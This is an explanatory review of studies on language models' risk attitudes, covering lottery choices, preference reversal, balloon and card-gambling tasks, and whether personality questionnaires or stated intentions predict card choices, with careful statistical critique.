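| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 4.8 | 244 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 11 | 149 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2.6 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
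| People | 96 | 7 | 0.01 | 7 |

For gains, every conversational model became at least ten times less reliable when it worked from a history instead of stated odds. GPT-4.1 changed most oddly, choosing systematically between gains and more or less at random between losses with stated odds, but doing the reverse with histories. The commercial reasoning models changed much less, but open-weight models changed a lot, even the reasoning versions. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reliability for gains fell from 1,000 to 7. People also became less systematic about gains when they read histories, but overall their choices moved closer to expected value, while the models' choices moved further away.

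A history also gives the chooser less information than the odds do. In 20 draws, a prize with a 10% chance fails to appear in about one history in eight. In the first pair, whose averages are so close, the worse option will have the better record in nearly half of all histories. So even a chooser who read the lists perfectly would sometimes choose differently from one who knew the odds. But luck in the draws is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the commercial reasoning models worked from the same kind of lists and their choices changed far less.

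The formula also contains an exponent that corresponds to 1 − θ for gains, but the estimates of it are too unstable to measure each chooser's risk aversion. For people reading stated odds, the exponent was 0.87, which gives a θ of 0.13 and would make them close to risk-neutral. In another version of the formula, which fitted the choices about equally well, it was 0.04, which would make them extremely risk-averse. Two open reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, chose almost identically when they read stated odds, yet their exponents were 0.85 and 1.33, which would make the first slightly risk-averse and the second risk-seeking. Ge and colleagues advise against treating these numbers as precise, and three pairs of lotteries are probably too few to estimate them reliably.

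### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose a small firm asks a model which of two sales leads to call first. One lead offers an 80% chance of a $300 job, and the other a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends the first. In a separate conversation, the firm asks what price to charge for each lead if it sold them, and the model prices the second higher.

The leads are worth $240 and $280 on average, so preferring the first and pricing the second higher are each defensible alone, but they contradict each other. Under the CRRA formula, a chooser with θ = 0.10 would value the two leads equally. Preferring the first lead implies a θ above 0.10, and pricing the second higher implies a θ below it. A person with the typical θ of 0.32 would prefer the first lead and should price it at about $216, compared with $131 for the second.

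Psychologists call this contradiction preference reversal, and they first found it in people. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had volunteers choose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, and later bid for each bet separately. Volunteers who had chosen the likely win often bid more for the other bet. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports the same pattern. Its participants chose the low-risk lottery well over half the time, but on average they valued the high-risk one more.

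In 2026 a researcher looked for preference reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using 28 pairs of gambles with small dollar prizes. The researcher asked each model in one conversation which gamble it preferred, and in two others what it would sell each gamble for. Each question was repeated ten times, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings each company offers.

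Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher 35% of the time, counting ties as half. Pairing its choices and prices at random gives a disagreement rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. Even a model answering by coin toss would score 50% on this measure of inconsistency, so the researcher also calculated the least disagreement possible under any pairing. This is 80% − 35% = 45 percentage points in the example and zero for the coin-tosser.

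| Average of four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Least possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The first figure, 48.4%, is almost what coin tosses would produce, but coin tosses would split evenly between the two directions, whereas these models mostly made the same mistake as Lichtenstein and Slovic's volunteers. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble in a pair was plainly better, so they could compare gambles in general. More reasoning made every model more consistent, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The total rate fell by 17.7 points, but the minimum possible disagreement fell by only 7.1, so a good part of the improvement may just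 be less noise.

One possible explanation is that asking which gamble to take draws attention to the chance of winning, while asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. Models may also have picked up the pattern from half a century of writing about preference reversal, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The researcher cautions that answers at the highest setting were about ten times as long, so length could be responsible for some of the change, although Gemini's answers became more consistent without becoming longer. The researcher also notes that all the questions ran in separate conversations, so the experiment does not show whether a model would contradict itself within one, as people do. The researcher describes the work as unfinished and asks readers to criticise the method.

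A model that maximised expected value could not show the reversal, because it would choose and price lotteries by the same average. The 30.7% at the highest setting is therefore a little surprising, given that Ge and colleagues' reasoning models made nearly perfect expected-value choices. But Ge and colleagues asked only for choices, not for prices. Some of the 28 pairs were also close in expected value, so a reversal on those pairs would reduce the expected payoff very little.

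### Balloons in text

In the balloon task, a player decides after every pump whether to pump again. In the text version that Coda-Forno and colleagues ran in early 2024, a model answers "0" to inflate or "1" to skip, and each successful pump adds one point. The model plays ten balloons of each of three types, labelled A, B and C. The first pump has a 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128 chance of bursting the balloon, depending on the type, and the chance rises with each pump. The model has to learn from experience which letter goes with which starting chance.

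By the same arithmetic as for the 128-pump balloon, it is best to stop after 4, 16 and 64 pumps, which earns an average of 2, 8 and 32 points per balloon, respectively. A player who did this from the start would average about 420 points over the 30 balloons.

The models either never took a risk or kept inflating until they had lost everything. Both strategies earn nothing, which is presumably why Llama-2-70 and its chat version had the same score on the task despite behaving in opposite ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues counted the pumps on every balloon, because an average over surviving balloons can't be calculated for a player who bursts them all. With this measure, however, a player who always pumps appears only about a third bolder than one who follows the best strategy. Always pumping averages 28.5 pumps per balloon. The best strategy averages 21.3, because some balloons burst before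 the planned stopping point.

These extremes are probably weak evidence of the models' attitudes to risk. The example prompt in *CogBench* does not make clear how many pumps the current balloon has already had. If the real prompts also left this out, the model would read the same text after every safe pump. At temperature zero it would then give the same answer each time, so it would have to end up at one extreme or the other. A slight preference for writing "0" over "1" would be enough to make it look reckless.

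Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Across the ten behavioural measures in their benchmark, models with this training were on average 11.7% closer to human behaviour. They report no such effect for balloon risk in particular. The Llama pair shows that further training can reverse a model's behaviour in the task, but the chat version had also been trained in conversation, and one pair is too few to establish how feedback usually changes behaviour. Ge and colleagues compared Olmo 3 models before and after a related kind of preference training and found no consistent effect on lottery choices. The one large change was in Olmo-3-7B-Think, which chose far more systematically from histories of gains after this training, with β rising from 22 to 1,000.

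Coda-Forno and colleagues had expected commercial models to be more cautious than open ones, since companies often add hidden instructions that encourage safe behaviour. In their regression, however, commercial models took more risks on the balloons. Only six of the 35 models were commercial, and 24 of the 29 open ones derived from Llama 2, so the comparison has few independent cases, even though the regression allows for related models. Because the models behaved at the extremes, the result mainly reflects how many in each group kept inflating.

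In a newer version of the balloon task, the model decides once instead of repeatedly. Kocielnik and colleagues used this version to test the effect of altering a model's internal activations. They told the model what each pump earns and that the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and asked how many pumps it would make. The model has no odds or past balloons to learn from, so it has to guess how soon the balloon will burst.

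### Bets with known odds

The Cambridge Gambling Task removes that uncertainty. A token is behind one of ten boxes, some red and the rest blue, and the player guesses the colour and stakes part of their points on the guess. The player wins the amount staked if the guess is correct and loses it otherwise. With six red boxes and four blue, a bet on red gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average for each point staked. With nine red boxes, it gains 0.8. A risk-neutral player should always stake the maximum. A CRRA player with θ = 1 and no wealth besides the points should stake 20% of them in the first case and 80% in the second.

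*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that people raised their bets considerably as the odds improved, as a risk-averse player should. OpenAI's o4-mini and a DeepSeek model bet around 90% whatever the odds, and Claude always bet above 60%. The most cautious model usually bet less than 30%, but somewhat more when the odds were good.

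The paper describes the models as more rigid than people, but the high bettors and the low bettor were rigid in different ways. Betting 90% on every round is close to what a risk-neutral player would do, and it earns a lot of points. Betting under 30% even at good odds is hard to explain by ordinary risk aversion, because a player cautious enough to bet so little at nine boxes out of ten should bet almost nothing at six. Describing a model's behaviour in this task therefore requires both its average bet and how much its bets vary with the odds, and a label such as "risk-averse" gives at most one of these.

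### Predicting what other people would choose

Researchers also use models to predict human choices, and these predictions are easily mistaken for the model's own preferences. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used lottery choices from 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka (all taxi drivers) and 145 in Nanjing. The researchers told GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to choose as each person would, given the person's age, gender, education, income and city. They ran each choice three times and kept the majority answer, then estimated θ for the real and simulated people.

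| City | Real people | GPT-4o's predictions | o1-mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One of the Sydney lotteries pays either 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 10.25. Under the θ estimated from real Sydney respondents, the lottery is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of about 7.3. That amount falls to 5.6 under the θ from o1-mini's predictions and to 1.7 under the θ from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o predicted that people would be extremely risk-averse, even though the prompt included an instruction to pay particular attention to differences in expected value. The prompt also mentioned that the survey was about risk attitudes, which may have encouraged caution.

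Song and colleagues conclude that both models are more risk-averse than people, but in their own figures o1-mini's simulated Hong Kong residents took more risk than the real ones. The distribution of simulated attitudes had much the same shape in every city, while the real distributions differed and sometimes had nearly two peaks. The models appear to have simulated a standard cautious person, with too little adjustment for each individual.

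Prompting in Chinese made the predictions worse, even though most of the original data from Hong Kong and Nanjing was in Chinese. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's θ rose from 0.357 with English prompts to 0.951 with Chinese prompts, against a true figure of 0.130. For Hong Kong, o1-mini had already underestimated people's risk aversion in English, and its figure fell further in Chinese, from 0.509 to 0.390.

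These predictions don't show that GPT-4o is itself risk-averse, since a bold investor who thinks most people are timid would make the same ones. When it isn't assigned a character, GPT-4o prices gambles close to their expected value. Some of that difference could arise because pricing gambles and choosing between them can reveal different preferences, an effect known as preference reversal. More importantly, one task measures what GPT-4o expects other people to do, while the other measures how it values gambles itself. A model could predict the choices of people in Sydney poorly and still report its own attitude accurately, and researchers who compared its self-report with those predictions would wrongly conclude that the self-report was false.

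### What a questionnaire could match

If a model picks the safer of two gambles but puts a higher price on the riskier one, its choices are risk-averse but its prices are not, so neither "yes" nor "no" correctly answers whether it is risk-averse. As with people, a mismatch between a self-report and one task is therefore weak evidence against the self-report, unless other tasks disagree with it too.

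For correlations, one can work out how much agreement is possible. Suppose that a researcher gives m tasks to a group of people or models, and that the tasks correlate with one another at r on average. However good a questionnaire is, its average correlation with the tasks cannot exceed

√((1 + (m − 1) × r) / m)

A questionnaire reaches this limit only if it measures exactly what the tasks have in common. If the tasks agree perfectly, r and the limit are both 1. For eight tasks that correlate at 0.08, the average that Frey and colleagues found in people, the limit is √(1.56/8), or about 0.44. A questionnaire could correlate very strongly with one of the eight tasks, but it would then correlate less with the others.

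Models might be more consistent in how they rank against each other on risk than in their exact behaviour. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested kept their relative position on risk across very different tasks. This is compatible with preference reversal, because asking for prices could make every model look bolder without changing which one is most cautious. A questionnaire could then be of some use to a bank that wants the most cautious of several models. To find out how much a model will pay for a risky asset, the bank would have to ask it for prices, with the odds presented in the same form as the model will see them in use.

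## Personality scores against a card task in twelve models

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve models' scores on general personality questionnaires predicted their choices in a card game. The scores barely predicted how many cards a model turned over. Telling a model to be disciplined changed its scores a lot but had no reliable effect on its card choices. These weak results are probably due in part to the study's design, which gave few chances to detect a real link between traits and choices.

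### Two questionnaires and a card game

All twelve models were instruction-tuned, meaning that after learning to continue text, they were trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Four came from the Llama family and four from the Qwen family, and none was a reasoning model. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which is the ability to manage one's thoughts, feelings and actions in pursuit of a goal. It had to answer each statement with a single number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

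The game was the cold version of the Columbia Card Task. The prompt described the deck and included an instruction to maximise total points. The model again had to reply with only a number, in this case how many cards it would turn over.

Each model took every test 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and three temperatures. The system prompts hardly differed. One was empty, one told the model it was a helpful assistant, and one told it to respond to instructions. The researchers also measured stereotyping, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy, which here meant changing a moral judgement after the user disagreed with it.

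Because the models are told to maximise points, the card game is partly a test of arithmetic. The manual of Millisecond, which makes software for psychology experiments, describes a design with 27 kinds of round, one for each combination of the usual settings. In 18 of them, turning over even one card loses points on average, and a risk-neutral player would average about 3.6 cards across all 27. A model that averages ten cards under these settings may be risk-seeking, or it may be unable to do the calculation when it has to answer at once.

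### Which traits went with more cards

Han and colleagues used regressions to estimate how a model's behaviour in each task changed as its score on a trait rose. They counted an association as aligned if its sign matched the pattern in people. For risk-taking, they expected higher openness and extraversion to go with more cards, and higher conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-regulation to go with fewer. They considered the human evidence on neuroticism unclear. Signs chosen at random would match the human pattern 50% of the time.

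Across all the tasks, about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same sign as in humans. Agreeableness matched the human sign most often, in 62% of all its associations and 75% of its significant ones. Neuroticism matched it least often, in 45% of all its associations and 30% of its significant ones.

The researchers pooled the models in several ways for the card task only. A positive number in the table means that higher trait scores were associated with more cards.

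| Trait | Sign in people | All 12 models | Smaller models | Larger models | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | + | −0.43 | −0.66 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | − | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Extraversion | + | −0.66 | −1.89 | 1.05 | −1.48 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | − | −0.96 | −0.13 | −2.15 | 0.33 | −1.19 |
| Neuroticism | unclear | −0.79 | −0.32 | 0.01 | −0.46 | −1.10 |
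| Self-regulation | − | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.16 |

Judging by the size of the figures, the outcome seems to be measured in cards and the Big Five scores seem to run from 1 to 5. If so, larger models turned over about 3.5 more cards for each extra point of conscientiousness. The self-regulation figures are much smaller, probably because that questionnaire's total score has a much wider range.

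Only one of the 30 coefficients is significant at the 5% level. Among the Qwen models, higher self-regulation went with fewer cards (p < 0.001), as it does in humans. Another five coefficients are significant only at the 10% level, and four of these, including three for conscientiousness, have the opposite sign to the human results.

The larger models look somewhat more human. They match the human sign on four of the five traits that have an expected sign, while the smaller models match on two. But if the signs were random, at least four of the five would match about 19% of the time, and the larger models' one mismatch, on conscientiousness, is the largest coefficient in the table. Qwen also matches on four, but this isn't independent evidence, because the same Qwen models are included in the size groups.

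A personality score could be useful to a bank even if it predicted the opposite of what it predicts in humans, for example if conscientious models dependably turned over more cards. Conscientiousness comes closest to this. Its coefficient is positive in four of the five columns, but none of the four is significant at the 5% level, and the coefficient for the smaller models is negative. So the card results give a bank little useful evidence in either direction.

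Still, 24% of the associations across all tasks were significant, when only 5% would be expected if traits and behaviour were unrelated, or 10% with the looser test. Temperature could be responsible, because raising it affects answers both on the questionnaire and in the game, so the two scores can shift together without any trait behind them. Runs with the same prompt and temperature are also not fully independent, which can make an association look more certain than it is.

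### Would a human-sized link have shown up?

The Big Five predict specific behaviour weakly in people too. The same group acknowledges this in a later paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which puts the usual upper limit for such correlations at about 0.20. Frey and colleagues found an even lower average correlation, 0.06, between self-reports and risk tasks. Perhaps the models were as inconsistent as people are.

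One can check this roughly by assuming a true correlation and calculating what correlations 27 observations would produce. This assumes that the observations are independent.

| True correlation | Coefficients with the human sign | Significant coefficients with the human sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 62% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 99% |

The actual figures were about 54% and 52%, close to the first row. The first is based on up to 360 coefficients and the second on about 85, so even a correlation as weak as 0.06 should have raised both. The weak correlations found in humans therefore don't explain the models' results, provided that 27 runs of one model can be treated like 27 people.

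Repeated runs of a model still amount to one respondent, because they differ only in temperature, chance and system prompts with almost no content. Kocielnik and colleagues also note that earlier studies, including this one, gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, linked only by matched settings. If a model happens to call itself slightly more careful in one conversation, that doesn't affect how many cards it names in another. Only the nine combinations of prompt and temperature can produce a real association.

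A model could always describe itself as cautious and always turn over about three cards, with a little random variation in both. Its self-report would be accurate, but a regression across its 27 runs would show no association, because neither its disposition nor its self-description really changes. Finding no association within a model is therefore weak evidence that its self-report is wrong.

Comparing the models with one another would avoid this problem, but twelve are too few to detect a correlation as weak as the human one. Training may also have made the models too alike. Han and colleagues compared six of them with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their scores varied significantly less on five of the six traits. A narrower spread weakens correlations.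 If the spread of a trait halves, a correlation of 0.20 falls to about 0.10. Some models' scores on a trait varied too little for the researchers to assess the association.

### Questionnaires that never mention risk

Neither questionnaire measures willingness to take risks. Han and colleagues give the example of a model that reports low risk-taking but acts inconsistently with it, although they did not ask any model how much risk it takes. They found that a model's description of itself as organised or outgoing did not predict its card choices, but someone can be organised and still enjoy gambling.

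The expected signs are also less certain than the scoring makes them look. They come partly from research on everyday conduct, such as how safely construction workers behave, and those associations may not hold in a card game. Frey and colleagues found the same signs in their volunteers, but for a general factor that was almost unrelated to the tasks. People scored the same way on their card choices might not do much better than chance either.

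The researchers say they chose the Big Five because it is widely used, easy to interpret and linked to behaviour in people, and they suggest that others try different inventories. In later work they added DOSPERT, which, unlike the Big Five, asks about risk.

They also respond to the worry that the models had seen these tests in training. They argue that having read about a questionnaire and a card game would not by itself make a model's answers to one fit its choices in the other, so the lack of fit is still informative. This is a fair reply to the concern that exposure creates false agreement, but it doesn't address the possibility that exposure removes real agreement. A model that has learnt a standard answer to the card task will give that answer whatever its personality scores are, so the scores cannot predict its choices.

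Kocielnik and colleagues later put the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, with 11 models. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing on the card task. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.02 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.15), where a positive value means the models matched the pattern in people. Questions about the card game itself did better. Separate conversations therefore do not fully explain the weak correlations, and the choice of questionnaire seems to matter as well.

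### Telling a model to be disciplined

A trait prompt can supply the variation that repeated runs lack, because it gives the model a different character. Han and colleagues told models to be disciplined and goal-oriented, using these and similar words, and compared the results with those under the default prompts. They used three styles of instruction, either telling the model that it was a character with these traits, asking for responses that matched a first-person description, or telling it to adopt the identity and stick strictly to it. They wrote each style with three slightly different sets of adjectives.

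To measure the effect, the researchers used logistic regressions to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the trait prompt. One set of regressions used all six personality scores together, and the other used only the number of cards. The researchers expressed each score in standard deviations, so a coefficient b means that a one-standard-deviation rise multiplies the odds that the prompt was present by e^b.

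| Score used to detect the self-regulation prompt | Coefficient across the three styles | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported self-regulation | about 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-reported conscientiousness | about 4.2 to 4.8 | 67 to 122 |
| Number of cards | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

Both self-report coefficients were significant, but none of the three card-task coefficients was. The prompt's effect was even clearer in conscientiousness than in self-regulation. That makes sense, since "disciplined" and "organised" could both describe a conscientious person. The models may also have mainly been matching the questionnaire's vocabulary to the words in the prompt, which requires no change in disposition.

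Each coefficient in the backward regressions describes what one score adds to the prediction when the other five stay fixed, so a negative coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt lowered that trait. If a prompt raises conscientiousness a lot and openness a little, openness can get a negative coefficient even though it rose. Han and colleagues take the negative coefficients for agreeableness and openness to mean that the prompt reduced both traits. A table of average scores with and without the prompt would show whether it did.

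This matters less for the cards, because the number of cards was the only behavioural score in its regression. When an effect is small, the coefficient is roughly the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. The three estimates therefore differ in direction, ranging from about 0.14 standard deviations fewer cards with the prompt to about 0.20 more.

A non-significant estimate is still compatible with a range of real effects, and the published figures give a rough idea of that range. An estimate of 0.20 that fails the 5% test must have a standard error of at least about 0.10. In a parallel experiment, the researchers told models to be agreeable and tried to detect the prompt from their sycophancy. The coefficients ran from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one was significant at the 0.1% level. If that was the 0.32, its standard error was below 0.10. Assuming a standard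 error of 0.10 for the card task too, the estimate of −0.14 has a 95% interval from about −0.34 to 0.06, so the data cannot rule out a reduction of a third of a standard deviation for that style of prompt.

If traits and card choices were linked in models as in people, the expected shift in cards would be roughly the shift in the trait multiplied by the correlation. Suppose the prompt raised self-regulation by two standard deviations, a big change. With a correlation of 0.06, the number of cards would then fall by 0.12 standard deviations, and with a correlation of 0.20, by 0.40. This experiment would probably have missed the smaller effect, but the larger one should have shown up in at least one of the three styles. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link between the stated trait and the cards, but gives little evidence about a link as weak as the one between risk questionnaires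 and tasks in people.

Pooling the models could also hide effects that cancel out. The goal in the prompt is to score as many points as possible, so a disciplined, goal-oriented player should turn over the number of cards that maximizes its expected score. A model that normally turns over too many cards would then turn over fewer, and one that is too timid would turn over more. The adjectives don't include "cautious", and one of them, "persistent", might even encourage a model to keep going.

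The experiment doesn't show that trait prompts generally leave risky choices unchanged, and other researchers' personality prompts did change the prices that models put on gambles. But if a bank told a trading model to be disciplined, the model's new description of itself would not prove that it would trade more carefully.

### Later versions and rival explanations

*Tracing Human-like Traits in LLMs*, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, has nearly the same abstract as *The Personality Illusion* and seems to be an earlier draft of it. A workshop at another conference, NeurIPS, accepted *The Personality Illusion* in 2025, and the ICML 2026 version has the same abstract. The ICML 2026 version covers 18 models, which may be the twelve plus the six base models. According to its summary for general readers, personality prompts have a "much weaker effect" on behaviour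 than on self-description. This fits the estimates better than the project page's statement that even state-of-the-art models "fail to act in line with their reported traits".

In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues listed three possible explanations for results like these. A model may compute its self-reports and its choices from different internal representations, so that changing one does not change the other. It may use a single representation that affects the two differently. Or the gap between self-reports and choices may come only from the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

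The 2025 experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers saw only the models' inputs and outputs. A simpler possibility is the mismatch between the questionnaires and the game, which would produce much the same results even in a model with one consistent attitude to risk. Testing this requires asking the model about the exact choice it is going to make.

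## Stated intentions for one task, in the same and in separate conversations

Broad personality scores may have failed to predict card choices because they measure the wrong thing. In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tested this possibility in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models whether they intended to play the Columbia Card Task cautiously or boldly, and then had them play it. Stated intentions predicted card choices weakly, with an average correlation of 0.22 when the questions and the game were in the same conversation and 0.12 when they were in separate ones. Big Five scores did not predict them, much as in the group's earlier experiment.

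### What an intention item asks

According to the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, published in 1991, people's actions depend mainly on their intentions, which depend on three things. *Theory of Planned Behaviour*, a summary from Newcastle University, lists these as attitude (how good or bad someone feels about the action), subjective norm (what they think people important to them expect) and perceived behavioural control (how far they believe they can do it). Control also affects actions separately from intentions, because a smoker may fully intend to quit and still fail.

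According to Ajzen's guide, *TPB Questionnaire Construction*, researchers have to define a behaviour by its target, action, context and time before writing any questions. In one item from the card experiment, the model rates, from 1 to 7, its agreement that it intends to follow a loss-averse strategy throughout the next 20 rounds of the card task. The action is following, the target is a loss-averse strategy, the context is the card task and the time is the next 20 rounds. A Big Five item such as "I see myself as someone who worries a lot" doesn't specify any of these. In a meta-analysis cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, people's intentions correlated with their behaviour at about 0.47. That is more than twice the usual limit for correlations between broad traits and behaviour.

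The intention item specifies when and where, but not how many cards a loss-averse player turns over, so turning over 12 cards a round could reasonably count as loss-averse. Asking for the planned number of cards would fix this, but in a text-only game that question would be almost the same as the game itself.

### How the experiment worked

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Four were commercial (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and seven had open weights. In each run, a model rated 13 statements about either a loss-averse or a gain-seeking strategy and played 20 rounds of cards. It also completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The prompts told the model to answer as a study participant and not to mention being an AI, but never told it to act on its earlier answers.

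As in the group's earlier experiment, a model's 27 runs differed only in temperature, random draws and nearly empty system prompts. With two strategies, each model had 54 observations. The researchers calculated the correlation for each model and then averaged across models, so the result doesn't depend on some models being more risk-seeking than others.

The card game was harsher than the usual version. A loss card wiped out all the round's gains as well as adding a penalty. With one loss card among the 32, a player who plans to turn over k cards, at g points per gain card and with a penalty of L, earns on average

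k/32 × (g × (32 − k) − L)

This is highest at k = 16 − L/(2g). With gains of 10 and a penalty of 50, the best plan is 13 or 14 cards. The best number falls to seven with two loss cards in the deck and to four with three loss cards. Across all 27 combinations of gains, penalties and loss cards in the study, a risk-neutral player would average about eight cards.

Kocielnik and colleagues scored each game by how well it matched the strategy in the questions. If k is the number of cards turned over, the natural score is k/32 for the gain-seeking strategy and 1 − k/32 for the loss-averse one, and their statistics fit this. A player who turns over eight cards would then score 0.75 on the loss-averse strategy, even though a risk-neutral player would choose about eight. A high loss-averse score therefore isn't evidence of an unusual dislike of losses.

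### Results for each model

The table shows the same-session correlations. A positive number means a model played more in line with a strategy when it had rated that strategy higher. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Model | Intention | Perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.78* | 0.69* |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.53* | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50* | −0.32* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29* | 0.21 |
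| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.17 | 0.30* |
| Phi-4 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.21 | 0.27* |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Hardly any of the 11 models are close to the average of 0.22 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.30). Intentions significantly predicted choices in four of them, and the other seven average almost exactly zero. Which company developed the model doesn't explain the difference, since one Claude model is at the top of the table and another is at the bottom.

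Perceived control did worse than stated intentions, at 0.14, although one would expect it to do best because Kocielnik and colleagues had matched the card task to it on theoretical grounds. Attitude did worse still, at 0.02. Mistral Large is the most puzzling case, because it followed a strategy more closely when it stated a stronger intention to follow it, but less closely when it reported more confidence that it could.

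The correlation was stronger in a check that accounted for any tendency to agree with every statement. A model with this tendency will rate both strategies highly, which obscures the correlation. The researchers therefore correlated the difference between a model's ratings of the two strategies under the same settings with the difference in cards turned over. For intention, this correlation was 0.46 (0.36 to 0.54). However, it combines 297 pairs of games from all 11 models, so some of it could come from differences between models. The interval also treats repeated runs of one model as independent.

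The researchers matched only two Big Five traits to the card task, and the correlations were 0.06 for openness and 0.02 for neuroticism. The comparison favours intentions by design, since the intention items name the strategy that the scoring uses. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test specificity. But unlike the Big Five items, the intention items mention both risk and this particular game. Adding DOSPERT, which asks about risk but not about cards, would have helped to show which difference matters.

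### A shared disposition or priming

A model's questionnaire answers may agree with its choices in a game within the same session because a stable tendency shaped both or because the questionnaire primed the choices. Running the two in separate sessions, with the same model and settings, keeps the questionnaire out of the game's conversation. The agreement should then persist if it came from a stable tendency and disappear if it came from priming.

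Two other tasks in the experiment roughly illustrate each outcome. In the honesty task, the models reported how confident they were in their answers to factual questions, then rated their confidence again. Sycophancy again meant changing a moral judgement after a user disagreed. The last two columns give the correlation between the two kinds of session, first for a model's answers and then for its behaviour.

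| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Repeatability of answers | Repeatability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Cards (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

In separate conversations, most of the agreement on honesty remained, but the agreement on sycophancy disappeared. The card task was in between, with a weak correlation of 0.22 that fell by 0.10 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.26). The data are therefore compatible with both no fall and the loss of the whole correlation. In an October 2026 paper that used intention statements to build steering directions, Kocielnik and colleagues summarised their June findings as agreement "only within a session", but the evidence on card choices doesn't support such a firm conclusion.

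The average number of cards gives much clearer evidence of priming. Models that played in a separate session turned over 8.9 cards a round, close to the risk-neutral average. After questions about a loss-averse strategy in the same session, they turned over 8.1, and after questions about a gain-seeking strategy, they turned over 18.9, though no one had told them to adopt either strategy. Turning over 19 cards is also a poor strategy. With gains of 10, a penalty of 50 and equal numbers of rounds with one, two and three loss cards, it earns roughly nothing on average, while turning over eight earns about 24 points a round.

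The topic of the questions seems to have influenced the models' card choices more than their own earlier answers did. Changing the strategy in the questions moved card choices by 2.9 standard deviations and stated attitudes by only 1.6, though the difference between these shifts was not quite significant (p = 0.067). The correlation between intentions and play was only 0.22, weaker than one would expect if the models were mainly acting to match their earlier answers. A researcher could separate the two influences by writing false answers into the conversation. If a model played boldly after questions about gain-seeking, even when the transcript showed it rejecting that strategy, it would be responding to the questions.

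Even the Big Five questionnaire changed how models played, although it has nothing to do with cards. Models that had just completed it turned over 13.2 cards on average. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering it makes traits and values more prominent, which then influences what the model writes. But any long block of text and numbers might have a similar effect, and a questionnaire about an unrelated subject, such as kitchen appliances, would be a useful control. *CAPE* (2025) reports that earlier personality questions in a conversation can also shift the traits that a model shows when answering later ones.

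Asking people about their intentions may also change what they do, though the evidence is mixed. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) pooled 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found a small average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, with smaller effects for riskier behaviours. In a commentary on that paper, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) note that their own review reached a different conclusion, and they consider the case for using such questions in public health limited.

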